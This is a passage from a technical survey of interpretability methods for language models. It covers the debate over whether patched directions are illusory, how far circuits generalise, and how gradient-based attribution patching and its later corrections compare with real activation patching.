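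In MLP layers, many directions could produce this effect. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers in the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to IOI, and the residual stream after that layer.

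The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A reduction of 100% removes the model's average preference, and a larger one reverses it. The middle column leaves out the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, on the name movers' queries.

| Location | Learned direction | Connected part only | Whole activation |
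|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the layer learned.

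Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL and connected it to model editing. Meng and colleagues had changed a model's stored facts with a small edit to one MLP layer's weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits by intervening on a single direction, and the intervention almost entirely failed without its disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer originally stored the fact.

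In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". This group had developed DAS, and Geiger had also helped write parts of the paper under criticism. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the number. Keeping only its connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject a correct explanation.

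That calculation uses a shortened vector, while the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy worse. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives 5 under the rescaled test, because this network has only one connected direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works, though the general point about natural variation holds.

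Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. The logit difference can fall by half without changing an answer, for instance if the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, and that three with effects this large would together change the answer. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so the fitting may only have found a way to produce one answer. This objection does not apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

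The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In their IOI experiment, Wu and colleagues changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases with a residual stream direction and 4% with an MLP direction. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates is part of the explanation of the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, and that there is no agreed definition of a true explanation. They consider cancellation unlikely because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. They advise searching in the residual stream, which later components must read, and checking any direction by means other than its effect on the output.

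### How far a result generalises

Nanda distinguishes two ways an explanation can fall short. It can be specific, covering a component's behaviour only on certain prompts rather than on any text, or incomplete, leaving out part of how the component does its task. Early accounts of induction heads were fairly general but incomplete, because the heads also match several preceding tokens, not just the current one. The IOI account is specific because it covers the heads' behaviour only on IOI sentences. Patching tends to produce specific explanations because it always starts from a chosen set of prompts.

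Patching on a narrow set of prompts can miss part of what a head does. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a small model that completes Python documentation. They found that head 1.4 acts as an induction head in one part of the prompt and attends to the previous token in another. With a narrower set of prompts, a researcher might have seen only the first behaviour and labelled it an induction head. Yet Nanda notes that it does very badly on repeated random tokens, a standard test for such heads. The account is also incomplete, as the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

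The label "backup name mover" may fit only the IOI task. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when the main name movers are intact.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how stable and distinctive circuits are in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included IOI, addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts with two fast approximations to patching (EAP-IG and RelP) and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers, and once with individual neurons.

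They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the accuracy lost on its own task with the average loss from zeroing the other tasks' circuits.

| Parts | Method | Median consistency | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
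| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but it also damaged performance on other tasks. The heads and MLP layers found only for addition were an exception, since removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. Neuron circuits varied greatly between examples but were specific to their tasks, except that removing the IOI circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged.

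These results are evidence against treating a circuit as a separate module that a developer could remove without affecting other abilities, but weaker evidence against patching itself. Setting an MLP layer to zero deletes everything it does, while patching between matched prompts changes only what differs between them. A layer could carry information specific to addition and still be essential to every other task. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead of zeros, but averages also remove information that a matched prompt would preserve.

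The choice of approximation also affected the results. Overlap between two circuits was measured as the number of heads and MLP layers in both, divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a higher average overlap of 0.56.

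## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Activation patching tests each activation with a separate run, which becomes impractical when there are too many activations. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching (AtP) instead estimates the effects of patching all of them in a single calculation.

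### The linear approximation

Take the corrupted run and let one activation $a$ vary, with the later layers recomputing as usual. The metric is then a function of that activation, $f(a)$. A denoising patch moves the activation from its corrupted value to its clean value, so its true effect is $f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}})$. Attribution patching replaces $f$ with its first-order Taylor expansion, the straight-line approximation that matches the value and slope of $f$ at the corrupted activation:

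$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx f(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

Subtracting $f(a_{\text{corr}})$ from both sides gives the estimate:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla f(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Suppose an activation's two numbers are (1, 4) in the corrupted run and (3, 3) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0.8.

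Developers normally use backpropagation to find gradients for a model's weights during training, but one backward pass also gives the gradient for every activation. A clean forward pass, a corrupted forward pass and a corrupted backward pass are therefore enough to apply the formula to every component.

Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Activation patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is equivalent to about four forward passes, so it uses about 30,000 times less compute. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then split up only the heads that matter.

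Linearity also makes the scores additive. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because a later head's activation depends partly on earlier heads.

The method extends to paths between components, where it saves even more compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. The estimated effect of an early component through one later component is the change in the early component's output multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the later component's input. On IOI, Nanda recovered some of the known connections this way, including those from the two induction heads and the duplicate token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition head 8.6, and from 8.6 to the name movers.

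### Nanda's test on indirect object identification

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The estimates matched the real effects well for the outputs of attention heads, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most whole layers. The exceptions were the first MLP layer and the residual stream, where the estimates were poor.

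A linear approximation works best for small changes. One head contributes a small part of the residual stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces everything at that position. Nanda suggests that the approximation works poorly for the first MLP layer partly because, in GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so there is no particular reason for the model to behave smoothly at values between two of them.

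Nanda had expected the gradient estimate to work almost perfectly for patches to the residual stream near the final layer, since the logits are nearly a linear function of it, but LayerNorm prevented this. LayerNorm divides out the stream's size, so scaling the whole stream doesn't change LayerNorm's output. The gradient estimate therefore leaves out any part of a patch that points along the existing stream.

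A two-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose LayerNorm scales every vector to length 1, and a patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both vectors already have length 1, so LayerNorm leaves them unchanged and the true patched output is (0, 1). The gradient approximation includes the increase in the second coordinate but not the decrease in the first, so it predicts (1, 1). This error matters little for a small patch in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because most of the patch is nearly perpendicular to the stream.

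Nanda suggests treating LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant, which gives the exact answer in this example. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same simplified setting and found that this improves the estimate when the old and new vectors have similar lengths but point in quite different directions. It usually makes the estimate worse when the vectors are close together, as they are when a researcher patches a single head or neuron.

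Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous methods to test. Researchers can then run real activation patching on the highest-scoring components, which exposes any false positives. False negatives are more serious, because an important component with a low score never gets this second test. Nanda argued that attribution patching mostly fails where real patching fails too. For example, neither method detects the inputs to an AND gate when they are denoised one at a time.

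### Two causes of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of false negative that this defence doesn't cover, because activation patching does detect the components. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each. They used noising, so their gradients come from the clean run, but the formula is otherwise the same.

The first cause is saturation, which Nanda had also listed as a likely weakness. When only one key changes, the softmax that produces its attention weight $w$ reduces to

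$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is that position's attention score relative to the scores of the other positions. This curve is almost flat when $w$ is near 0 or 1. Suppose a patch moves $s$ from −6 to 2. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88, an increase of about 0.88. The slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so over a distance of 8 the gradient predicts an increase of 0.02. The head may have started attending to a crucial word, but attribution patching barely registers the change.

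To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax with the patched query or key to get the true change in the attention weights, then multiply that change by the gradient of the metric with respect to those weights. In the example, the estimate now uses 0.88 instead of 0.02, although it still treats the rest of the model as linear. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

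The second cause is cancellation, which can turn a modest error in one part of an effect into a large relative error in the total. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −4.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 50 times too small.

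The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer always gives 0. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 5.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten passes gives 0.01. The total is 5.1, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.46. In a 36-layer model the same component would score only 0.15, because the 5.0 is averaged with more passes that give 0.01, but that is still 15 times the original estimate.

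GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer of the model, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues examined the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected in one factual recall example. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have had another source, such as cancellation between two indirect routes.

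AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a sampling check. They set aside the components with the highest scores and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test uses these differences to set an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a chosen confidence level. The check assumes that the effects of components in a subset roughly add up, so strong interactions could make its result wrong.

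### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched either individual neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, separately at each position. The prompts included one pair for IOI, one for naming a city's country and one made of unrelated text fragments, as well as sets of 120 IOI pairs and 100 pairs that called for "a" or "an".

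They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check candidates with real patches. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components and then narrowing down. AtP\* improved on it. Both worked only somewhat less well on the unrelated fragments, which suggests that the method does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

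Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Kramár and colleagues' main tests used the log probability of the correct answer, not the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend. Logit difference is linear in the final logits, so it might have suited attribution patching better. A brief comparison of three metrics on IOI suggested that the choice made little difference. The direction of patching mattered more. AtP\* did notably worse on IOI with denoising than with noising, and Kramár and colleagues could not explain why. They judged only whether the methods ranked components correctly, so their results don't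 show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

### Correcting the estimates

Two later studies address the sizes directly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. (This is Luyang Zhang, not Nanda's co-author Fred Zhang.) If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the corrected estimate is

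$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla f\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The new term measures how the slope changes along the patch. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into equal steps and recalculate both terms at each step. In the saturation example, using one step raises the estimate for the attention weight from 0.02 to 0.10, and using five steps gives 0.92, close to the true value of 0.88.

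Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. They compared the curvature of each neuron's activation function with that of the whole path from the neuron to the output. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

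Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier repairs, including AtP\*, were incomplete because they dealt only with local effects. This criticism fits the softmax repair better than it fits GradDrop, which changes how gradients pass through later layers. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different units, so they have not shown that their correction is more accurate than AtP\*.

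The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
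| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

The five-step correction cut the error in Llama-3.1 8B by 82% on IOI but by only 8% on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error.

The correction had a smaller effect on rankings. Attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects on IOI in GPT-2, and with the correction it found all 20. The correction helped most with borderline cases such as head 4.11, which ranked 7th by real patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction.

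The correction also uses up much of the compute that attribution patching saves. It needs two backward passes per head and prompt for one step, and ten for five steps, whereas attribution patching covers all heads with one backward pass. Actually patching a single head takes only one forward pass, so a researcher who doubts the scores of a few heads could patch those heads with less compute than correcting their scores would take.

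*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) takes that less compute-intensive route with Guided-AP, a method that uses real patches to replace some estimates and correct the others. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so Guided-AP patches a small sample of components with high, medium and low scores, finds the median error, and shifts the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. It uses the rest of its patching budget on the components with the highest scores.

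With 256 real patches per layer, Guided-AP had a lower average error for neurons in Gemma-2 9B than spending the same running time only on real patches of the highest-scoring components. The error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. In Qwen3-32B the reductions were 14% to 18%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, so the correction mainly improves estimates for the many smaller effects.

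Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct that component's average effect on new ones. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the error in these averages on factual recall by 75% to 79%, with no real patches on the new prompts. On IOI, it raised the error by 52% in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this increase to having patched mainly high-scoring heads, whose errors on those prompts were a poor guide to their average errors.

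RelP (relevance patching), a 2025 method that Nanda co-authored, instead replaces the gradients in the backward pass with coefficients that pass credit from the output back to earlier components.

### Circuit discovery and a test in robotics

Accurate estimates for individual components do not guarantee a good circuit. The MIB benchmark tests circuits directly, and the best score is 0. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, circuits from real patches of individual connections scored 0.02, those from attribution patching with matched prompts scored 0.03, and random circuits scored 0.75. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, real patching scored 0.49, much worse than attribution patching's 0.15. A variant that combines gradients from several points between the two prompts (EAP-IG) scored 0.02 and was the best method on average across the benchmark.

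Real patching may have done worse in Qwen because it was so slow that the benchmark's developers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. Attribution patching's good results came from scoring connections. When the developers used it to score whole components instead, its circuit for GPT-2 Small got 0.38, partly because keeping a component also meant keeping all its outgoing connections.

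Evidence from outside language models is mixed. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text, and patched the residual stream after self-attention in the part of each model that generates movements. Gradient estimates correlated strongly with the effects of real patches in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but not significantly in π0.5 (r = 0.089, p = 0.49).

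Nanda had warned that attribution patching works badly on the residual stream, but that alone can't explain the result, since the same kind of patch worked well in GR00T. The clearest failures in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In several layers, activation patching had a strongly negative effect where the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive. Excluding those instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the disagreement was not confined to them. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up as a patch passes through more non-linear layers, and advise against assuming that attribution patching will be reliable in a new architecture.
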